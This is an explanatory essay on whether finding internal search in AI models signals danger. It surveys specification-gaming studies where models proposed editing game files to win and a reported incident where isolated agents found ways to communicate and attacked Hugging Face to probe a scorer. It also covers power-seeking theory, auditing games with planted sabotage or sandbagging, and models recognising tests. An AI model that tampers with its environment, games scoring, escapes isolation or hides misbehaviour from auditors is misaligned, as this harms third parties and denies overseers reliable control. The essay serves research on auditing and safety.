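General-purpose language models have a much wider range of possible outputs than Stockfish, but many are weak at chess. *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026) had six models choose from lists of candidate moves in games against Stockfish set to a rating of 1320, an amateur level. Five of the six finished in positions about as bad as those of a player that chose at random. The exception, a reasoning version of Grok, came out slightly ahead. Against Stockfish set to 2200, Gemini 3.1 Pro finished about level in a typical game. Each result comes from only 20 games.

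In those games, a model could only pick moves. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) told AI agents to win against a chess engine in a setting where the agents could also affect the game in other ways. Some of the reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they act, tampered with the game instead of outplaying the engine. An agent can only do this if it has access to the system running the game.

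*Winning at All Cost* (Malmqvist, 2025) tested a related situation with OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and another developer's r1. The models received a written description of a tic-tac-toe game they were about to lose. The opponent held the centre and the two top corners, so it could complete a line at either bottom corner, and the model could block only one. The description also covered the files that ran the game and listed editing them as an available action. Each model gave one reply describing what it would do.

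The table shows how often the models chose to edit the files under six different system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives.

| System prompt | o1 | r1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Aim to win | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Never consider a losing move | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| "Evil" agent that aims to win | 11% | 48% | 75% |
| Do anything to win | 28% | 36% | 62% |
| Always find a creative way to win | 63% | 81% | 80% |

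Every model had the same actions available in all six conditions, so having many possible actions allowed tampering but did not make it likely. Most of the difference in behavior came from the prompt. When told never to consider a losing move, the models quit the game in 51–66% of cases.

Averaged over the prompts, o3-mini chose to edit files in 37.1% of cases, r1 in 27.5% and o1 in 17.5%. Malmqvist suggests that newer models with a stronger focus on reasoning may be more inclined to edit files. Three models are too few to establish that, since they also differ in how their developers trained them.

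The experiment doesn't replicate the chess study, because no game was running and no model could change anything. Malmqvist acknowledges that models might behave differently in a real environment, and that listing the edit command may have prompted them to consider using it. The experiment also didn't compare the models with people. Someone who read the same description might reasonably take it as a puzzle in which editing the files was the intended solution.

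### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a set of cybersecurity tasks. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor to work at OpenAI for six days. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had found a way to communicate. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

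Many of the agents had been unable to complete their tasks because OpenAI had unintentionally given them impossible ones. They looked for a way to get a passing score anyway, and according to METR, the attack on Hugging Face seemed to be mainly an attempt to find out how the automated scorer worked. Agents recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks but joined in regardless.

Passing one test is about as narrow an objective as winning at chess. The agents pursuing it attacked another company because they could take actions that reached that company, reason about what those actions might reveal, and use the results to choose what to do next.

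| Part | Stockfish | Models in the tic-tac-toe test | Agents in the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate actions | Legal chess moves | Moves and file edits, described in words | Whatever their software access allowed |
| Model of the world | Rules of chess | General knowledge of games and programs | General knowledge of software and testing |
| Objective | A win on the board | Depended on the prompt | A passing score |
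| Feedback | The opponent's moves | None | Results of actions and messages from other agents |

The agents also wrongly assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and most of their joint work before the attack went into getting round this check. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never put the check in place. A planner with a wrong model of the world can therefore do serious damage while making no progress towards its own objective.

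The group of agents withstood some setbacks. Agents handed work to one another, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. But their joint activity declined sharply after many of their runs ended on July 12, for reasons METR could not determine.

METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, and says these agents were often unreliable. Its conclusions rest on what the agents in the transcripts did and wrote, so they don't show whether the underlying networks run an internal search. They also don't show how much of the behaviour came from greater capability and how much from the tools, the impossible tasks and the number of agents.

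### Whether bounded services stay bounded

Eric Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI can take the form of many bounded services that can stay bounded as they improve. Hubinger and colleagues mention this as a possible way to avoid mesa-optimizers. A system trained only on a restricted task has less need to learn a general search, and a collection of such systems might still do everything that one general system could.

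Chess engines are a very good example of what Drexler has in mind, but an unusually easy one, because everything that counts towards an engine's rating happens on the board. By contrast, a travel-booking service would often do its job better if it could phone a hotel, check that a payment went through and change the booking when a flight is late.

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* predicts this kind of pressure to move from systems that only give answers to systems that act. The pressure can work through developers, who widen a system's scope because that makes it more useful, and doesn't have to come from the search. Rating lists give Stockfish's developers no reason to widen its scope, but OpenAI's agents needed to run software and see the results because the tasks tested this.

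Drexler's claim therefore holds up if it is about what developers can do, but we can't infer from the history of chess engines that developers will keep systems bounded when a wider scope would benefit them.

Leaving actions out of a system also differs from trying to contain a system that has them. Stockfish doesn't need a barrier to stop it from contacting other programs, because no sequence of chess moves would do that. OpenAI's agents could already use a wide range of software, so their isolation depended on barriers that had to withstand agents looking for ways round their tasks. Agents like these become harder to contain with barriers as they grow more capable, whereas a more capable chess engine still has only chess moves to choose from.

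### Dangerous plans without an agent

In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, Veedrac argues that a strong search over plans can be dangerous even if the system running it is not an agent. On this view, a program that only prints its best plan may still be unsafe, because the plan can cause harm if someone carries it out.

A plan can be dangerous only if its steps have effects that matter, however strong the search that produced it. Stockfish searches through plans in the form of long lines of play, but a person who played its recommended moves exactly could at worst lose a game.

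The tic-tac-toe test is closer to what Veedrac describes. The models could not act, yet in most replies to the "creative" prompt they proposed altering the game. A short script that carried out each reply would have turned these proposals into real tampering. This supports the idea that a harmful plan doesn't require an agent. It provides little evidence about how much strong search matters, because the proposals were simple and nobody examined how the models arrived at them.

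### Keeping options open

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a mathematical reason why capable systems might try to avoid being switched off. Its main example is a version of the game Pac-Man with three possible endings. A ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left, but if he goes right he survives and can end at either a cherry or an apple.

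Suppose the three endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and Pac-Man picks the best one. Death is worth 10 in two of the six possible orders, so Pac-Man goes right in the other four. He survives under most objectives because more of the endings require him to be alive.

The general result doesn't depend on maximizing anything. Let θ be a setting of the system, such as its objective, and let f(A | θ) and f(B | θ) be the chances that it brings about an outcome in set A or set B. The system is retargetable from A to B if there is a rearrangement φ that works on every setting favouring A:

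if f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), then f(B | φ·θ) > f(A | φ·θ).

For example, the rearrangement might swap the values of death and the cherry. It never turns two different settings into the same one, so each setting that favours A has its own counterpart that favours B. Therefore, at least as many rearranged settings favour B as favour A. If there are n such rearrangements and their results never overlap, at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A.

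One of Turner and Tadepalli's examples is a rule that involves no search. It takes a number from 1 to 6 and sends Pac-Man to his death only if the number is 1, so he survives for five of the six numbers. They contrast it with a "stubborn" rule that always chooses death. Their result doesn't apply to the stubborn rule because changing the number never changes its choice.

A chess program can be retargeted, but only among chess outcomes. Suppose it can either end the game at once by stalemate or play on and reach any one of nine other endings. If we gave the ten endings different values at random, stalemate would have the highest value in one case out of ten. The program would play on in the other nine, so it would tend to keep its options open on the board.

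The power supply is different, because no move affects it, whatever values we give to the endings of the game. Stockfish is more like the stubborn rule when it comes to being switched off, although it doesn't choose whether it stays on. The result could apply to it only if some of its actions affected the power supply and some settings led it to take those actions.

The result is about the share of possible settings, and developers don't choose settings at random. When Malmqvist told the models never to consider a losing move, they quit the game more often than not, which is consistent with the mathematics because some objectives favour giving up all further options. The attack on Hugging Face is hard to use as a test for a similar reason. The agents looked for general methods that would help with many tasks, which resembles a search for power, but they all had much the same objective, and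 such methods were directly useful for it.

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that learning methods will become more retargetable as they become more useful. If so, the concern grows with capability, but only for systems whose actions can affect whether they keep running or how many resources they have.

### Whether training produces inner search

The arguments so far assume that a system has some way of choosing between outcomes. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* questions whether training a neural network is likely to produce internal search.

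It responds to an argument by Hubinger and colleagues that a search can be a compact way to store complicated behaviour. For example, a list of every turn in a very long maze takes up much more space than a general method for finding a path. If training favours short programs, it might produce the general method even from a single maze.

According to the essay, training adjusts a network with a fixed amount of computation rather than looking for the shortest program. The network might run 50 steps in a row with 100 million multiplications in each, or 5 billion in total. If it compared 1,000 candidates, it could use only 5 million multiplications on each, while a network that responded directly could use all 5 billion to work out a single good answer. Search therefore has to help enough to make up for the smaller amount of computation per candidate.

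Hubinger and colleagues, like the essay, expect a penalty on computing time to discourage learned search, and they think a tree search supplied by programmers reduces the network's need to learn its own. The essay allows that search may develop where there are few shortcuts, such as in randomly generated mazes. The remaining disagreement is about whether the pressure for or against learned search is stronger in ordinary training.

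Later experiments are fairly consistent with this account. The clearest signs of learned search come from networks that play Sokoban, a maze-like puzzle with few shortcuts. The evidence is weaker for Leela's chess network, which is used with an external tree search, and for language models, although some of their planning grows with scale.

Commenters on the essay objected that it counts only comparing many candidates as search. One commenter uses "search" for any general method that takes an objective and returns a good plan, and points out that people solve hard problems mostly by breaking them into parts and using analogies. The essay's author replied that a person who considers only a few dozen possibilities is hardly searching. Under the broader definition, training may well select for search, but an auditor who found it would learn less about how the network works.

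Even if the essay is right, a trained network could still steer the world. The essay's argument explicitly does not cover the kind of control a thermostat performs. The fixed budget also applies to only one pass through the network. A language model can keep writing, and can compare plans in its text or by trying them out. An agent with tools can therefore search and re-plan even if each pass through its network does neither.

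## Tests of whether finding search identifies a dangerous model

An auditor who finds internal search in a network can treat the finding like a positive result on a medical test. How often such a result comes from a dangerous model depends on three numbers: the share of audited models that are dangerous, the share of dangerous models in which the auditor would find search, and the share of harmless models in which the auditor would find it.

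- Sensitivity is the share of dangerous models that the test flags.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless models that it flags.
- The base rate is the share of all models that are dangerous before anyone tests them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 1,000 models are dangerous. A search test flags 9 of these 10 and 40% of the 990 harmless models. An auditor then gives every flagged model an independent follow-up test, which flags 90% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones.

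| Group | Dangerous | Harmless | Share that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| Flagged by the search test | 9 | 396 | 2.2% |
| Flagged by both tests | 8.1 | 19.8 | 29% |

The search test flags 90% of the dangerous models, but about 98% of the models it flags are harmless. A flag multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by the ratio of the test's sensitivity to its false-alarm rate, which is 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. This raises the odds from 1 to 99 to about 1 to 44. The follow-up test has a ratio of 18, so a positive result on it raises the odds much more.

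The 29% figure assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If the search test also flags every harmless model that the follow-up test wrongly flags, both tests flag 49.5 harmless models, and only 14% of the models flagged twice are dangerous. The base rate also matters. If 100 of the 1,000 models were dangerous, the search test alone would flag 450 models, of which 20% would be dangerous.

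A search test also becomes less informative as more harmless models learn to plan. If the test flagged 95% of dangerous models and 90% of harmless ones, a flag would raise the chance that a model is dangerous from 1% to only 1.05%.

### Gradient descent inside a transformer

One kind of harmless optimization may be common in language models. In what is called in-context learning, a transformer picks up a pattern from examples in its input and applies it to a new case without any change to its weights. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, trained small transformers on inputs that each contained ten examples of a linear rule and one new question. The rule changed from input to input, so the network had to infer it from the examples.

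Gradient descent would solve this problem by starting with a guess W for the rule and repeatedly adjusting it to reduce the squared errors on the examples. A network can't adjust its own weights while it runs, but it can get the same result by changing the data. If a step changes W by ΔW, the new error on an example (x, y) is

(W + ΔW)x − y = Wx − (y − ΔW·x).

Subtracting ΔW·x from the answer therefore has the same effect as changing W. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that one layer of simplified attention can do this subtraction for every example at once.

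Suppose the rule is y = 2x, the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the question is what y is when x is 3, so the correct answer is 6. Starting from W = 0 with a step size of 0.2, the first layer's step gives ΔW = 1. The unexplained parts of the answers shrink from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2, and the prediction for the question becomes 3. A second layer halves the unexplained parts again and raises the prediction to 4.5, and a third raises it to 5.25.

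This shows only that a network could work this way. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer, its errors matched those of one step of gradient descent, even on inputs of a different size from those in training. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent because they also learned to correct for the shape of the error curve. The paper calls such networks "mesa-optimizers", a term that Hubinger and colleagues introduced.

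Each step adjusts one candidate instead of choosing among many, so some people would not call this search. But it does improve the candidate according to a definite objective, and a test for this would flag the network. The network is still harmless, because its candidates are linear rules and its objective is to fit the examples it is given. If someone replaced those examples with wrong ones, the network would fit the wrong ones, and nothing in the calculation would lead it to look for better data.

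It is less clear how much of this happens in full-sized language models. Von Oswald and colleagues expect their results to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) proposes that training on next-token prediction produces a similar process, in which the network builds a temporary model of each text while processing it. A review, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), calls the evidence overwhelming for simple supervised tasks, but says researchers had hardly tested more complex ones.

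Readers of *Clarifying mesa-optimization* also disagreed about the evidence. One cited an experiment in which a 12-layer transformer predicted about as well as a small network trained for 5,000 steps on the same examples. Another thought such results were inconclusive. Twelve layers can't carry out 5,000 plain training steps at one per layer, so similar accuracy doesn't show that the two used the same algorithm.

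If large language models do learn this way, a test that counts such learning as search will flag nearly all of them. A looser definition of search would also flag nearly all of them. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* points out that one could describe every attention layer as a search, since it scans many inputs and gives more weight to some of them.

### Other sources of false alarm

A tool can also report structure that training did not put there. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested sparse autoencoders, networks that break another network's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. A language model describes each feature, and researchers score the description by whether it helps a language model find where in a text the feature is active.

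Heap and colleagues applied this method to language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers. In many settings the random copies scored about as well as the trained models, especially at the larger sizes. As a control, they fed the trained models random numbers in place of words, and the scores fell to about chance. So the features of the random copies probably came from regularities in the text that the networks passed along without learning anything.

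In the random copies, features tended to respond to one word or a few words at every depth, whereas the trained models had more varied features in later layers. The usual scores did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues were not looking for search, but they mention an earlier study of chess data in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They recommend comparing every result with a randomized network, which would also suit a search test. The studies of Leela and its look-ahead already included such a comparison.

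Even if the search is real and the network learned it, it may not determine the output. Sandmann and colleagues found chess puzzles where Leela's later layers override the solution. Finding such a search in an audit is a false alarm only as long as the override lasts. Further training could weaken the override, as steering did in the experiments, and the search would then start to affect the output.

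A search can also determine the output and still have little effect on the world, as when a language model plans a rhyme. The same network might be more dangerous with access to a command line, and researchers can't distinguish these two uses by examining the network alone.

The opposite error is possible too, since a network that has learned harmful habits can do damage without comparing any plans.

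### What audits have looked for

Auditors have mostly looked for particular behaviours and goals. Their methods come partly from auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another team tries to find it. In a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, the model's hidden objective was to exploit errors in how its answers were scored. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found this objective.

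Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* repeated this game with AI agents as the auditors. A single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time, and it often failed because it fixated on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Tools for reading the model's activations and looking through its training data were important for winning. The agents used these tools to find out what the model was trying to do, not whether it searched.

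Sheshadri and colleagues tested a wider range of tools on 56 language models. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and additional training had taught it not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation it made ten guesses at the planted behaviour, and it succeeded if any was right.

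| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| With summaries from an automated tester | 30.9% |
| With changes to activations meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |
| With many sample answers whose openings were fixed in advance | 51.6% |
| With many samples of the model writing as the user | 53.2% |
| With many samples of the model continuing plain text | 58.0% |

The three best tools used only the model's inputs and outputs. Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for the models that were easiest to audit, but made results slightly worse for models that had received the stronger training against confessing.

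In one case, a sparse autoencoder revealed features for AI regulation and criticism of government. In 8 of 16 attempts, the agent given these features discovered a bias against regulating AI, compared with 1 of 16 without them. In another case, the autoencoder revealed features closely related to a model's habit of faking solutions to programming tests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the habit.

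The attempt to make models more honest often led them to confess to faults they did not have, and the investigating agent spent its time on these false leads. A tool can therefore reduce the number of real problems an audit finds as well as add false ones.

None of the tools in AuditBench was built to detect search. The benchmark also can't measure a false-alarm rate, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and the scoring doesn't penalise the agent for wrong guesses.

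For an audit in January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two harmless versions (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026). An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model, and a researcher who does this job in real audits had two hours to judge the results.

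The researcher identified all five models correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. One harmless model still looked suspicious because it had given a false report while acting as a monitor, and in a real audit that suspicion would have led to further checks.

The automated agent's own summary and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually recognized sabotage in individual conversations from the other two, but averaging the scores over thousands of conversations hid the evidence. The harmless models also misbehaved more than the publicly released version of Claude, so the saboteurs' average scores did not stand out.

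Five models, only two of them harmless, are too few to measure a false-alarm rate. A procedure that wrongly flagged 40% of harmless models would still clear both 36% of the time. Sixty per cent of the models were saboteurs, a far larger share than in the invented case. The saboteurs also did not try to hide, and Treutlein and colleagues say that models trained to conceal their aims, or able to recognize a test, might be harder to catch.

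The audit worked from conversations and didn't test for search. Such a test probably couldn't have separated the harmless models from the saboteurs, because all five came from the same version of Claude, and the additional training changed what they did with their abilities. If that version plans its code, all five presumably do. AuditBench's main results also come from models with a shared origin, 56 variations on one Llama model. A search test would flag all the models in such a set or none of them.

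A model that became dangerous during its original training might differ from a harmless one in more than its goals. Audits of planted behaviours can't show whether it does. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a study of tools for explaining model behaviour, says it is unclear whether a tool that helps find planted behaviours will also help find natural ones.

Deliberate underperformance has been harder to detect. In the game described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team of auditors had to find which of ten test models were deliberately doing badly on tests. Sheshadri and colleagues report that conversation alone was not enough to identify them. Probes and sparse autoencoders looked promising, but only after the game, when the researchers knew which models had underperformed on purpose. The paper warns that this is not strong evidence that the tools would have worked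 in a blind test. The same caution would apply to a test for search chosen after researchers already knew which models were dangerous.

Audits of real models before release also examine activations. For Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, Anthropic monitored activations during reinforcement learning and studied the internal representations behind destructive actions. In a separate risk report, Anthropic said the model appeared to be the best-aligned it had released, but sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles to a task. That is a more direct warning than finding search would be, because it describes something the model does when its first approach fails.

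### Search as a screening test

A screening test is useful if it reduces the number of models that need a more expensive examination without missing many dangerous ones, even if most of the models it flags are not dangerous. In the invented case, the search test cuts the number from 1,000 to 405 and misses one dangerous model. About 0.2% of the 595 models it clears are dangerous, compared with 1% of the original 1,000.

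This defence depends on the test's 90% sensitivity. If the test found only half of the dangerous models, it would clear 599 models, five of them dangerous. The chance that a cleared model was dangerous would be 0.8%, hardly lower than before the test, so an auditor would have little reason to skip the expensive examination.

High sensitivity may be hard to achieve. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicts that models will mix search with rules of thumb, which a test that looks for an orderly tree search would miss. It also predicts that there will be no clear red flags for optimization, and says that search in a small network probably would not look like search in a large one. A test that works on Sokoban networks might therefore fail on a language model. Loosening the test to catch more kinds of search would make it flag more harmless models.

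Screening is most useful when there are many models to examine. A company about to release one powerful model would probably give it a full audit whether or not the model searched. A test for search could still help the company decide where to look during the audit, but it wouldn't replace the audit.

### Changing the goal of a search

Even if most searches are harmless, finding one could also be useful because engineers might be able to read or change the model's goal there. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, proposed this in 2022 in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, under the name "Just Retarget the Search". He assumes that the model has an internal concept that corresponds to a suitable target, such as what the user intends, and that training has given it a general search that can work towards different targets. Engineers would then take three steps.

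1. Find the internal concept for the target.
2. Find the search.
3. Rewire the search so that it aims at that concept.

If this worked, it would solve the inner alignment problem, the risk that a network learns a different objective from the one its training was meant to teach. Engineers would set the objective themselves, so they would no longer have to infer it from behaviour.

Wentworth admits that engineers would probably have to express the target in the model's own concepts instead of finding it ready-made. They might also have to repeat the procedure throughout training, so that a half-formed search didn't acquire a bad goal first. They would still have to choose the right target, and he doesn't think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence. *The pointer resolution problem* adds that even if the model has concepts for the things people care about, those concepts could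 be very fuzzy.

Changing a search's objective may not be enough to redirect it, because other parts of the search can depend on the old objective. Stockfish's evaluation function estimates who is winning. If programmers wanted Stockfish to keep as many pawns as possible instead, that estimate would be a poor guide, and they would have to train a new evaluation function. Similarly, a network that compares only ten plans may have generated all ten to suit its old objective, so a new objective would select the best of ten unsuitable plans.

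The closest experiment is in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), which studied a 3.5-million-parameter network that had learned to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

In about 5,000 mazes where the network had to choose between the two, three measures of distance predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The network was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close to the point where the paths divided, so it had no single goal for an auditor to find.

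Mini and colleagues found where the network keeps track of the cheese. Halfway through, the network stores 128 grids of numbers, and 11 of these mark the cheese's position. When they replaced these 11 grids with ones from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the network's preferred move at the decision point changed in 40% of 200 mazes. Using grids from a maze where the cheese was in the same place changed it in 11%, so the grids also carry other information.

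They then set one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage, in a single grid, to a high value. The network often moved towards the place that number stood for instead of the real cheese. They measured their control by the average probability of each step on the direct path to a target. On small mazes, this was 0.647 when they changed one grid and 0.695 when they changed all eleven. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either, which suggests that other parts of the network also track it. Places far from the usual route to the top right corner were harder to target.

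The work by Mini and colleagues supports the idea that people can change a trained network's goal without retraining it. It offers less support for looking for search, because they found and edited the marker for a goal without showing that the network searched at all. Their control was also incomplete, because the goal was stored in several places and competed with another one. Wentworth's proposal needs a search that takes its objective from one place, and this network didn't have that arrangement.

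### Questions for a follow-up examination

An auditor who finds a search next needs to learn what it searches over. Its scope depends on the candidates, the predictions and the objective, and an auditor can study each by changing the model's input or surroundings. If the plan changes only with the wording of a poem, the search is probably about words, but if it changes when the model is given a password or evidence that someone is watching, the search covers much more. The auditor also needs to know which tools the model will have after release, because these determine whether a plan can affect anything outside the text.

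To test whether the search affects what the model does, the auditor should then alter the plan and compare the effect with that of random changes, as in the Sokoban experiments. The test should cover situations where a mistake would be serious, because a search that determines the model's actions in ordinary situations may not determine them in rare ones, as is the case with Leela.

An auditor can test how a system responds to disturbance by blocking its preferred route in a closed test environment. Suppose an agent has to copy a file and the usual command fails. It might report the failure, try another permitted command, or take someone else's password. The auditor could then restore the original conditions, block whatever method the agent used, and see whether it finds another. An agent that keeps reaching the same result by new and unauthorized means is steering its surroundings toward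 that result, even if no one has found a search inside it.

A model that can tell when it is being tested could behave well in all of these examinations, so passing three would be hardly more reassuring than passing one. Studying the model's activations may help if it can show that the model has noticed the test. The auditor also can't block every route or foresee every tool that users will connect, and a new tool can widen the scope of the model's search after the audit.
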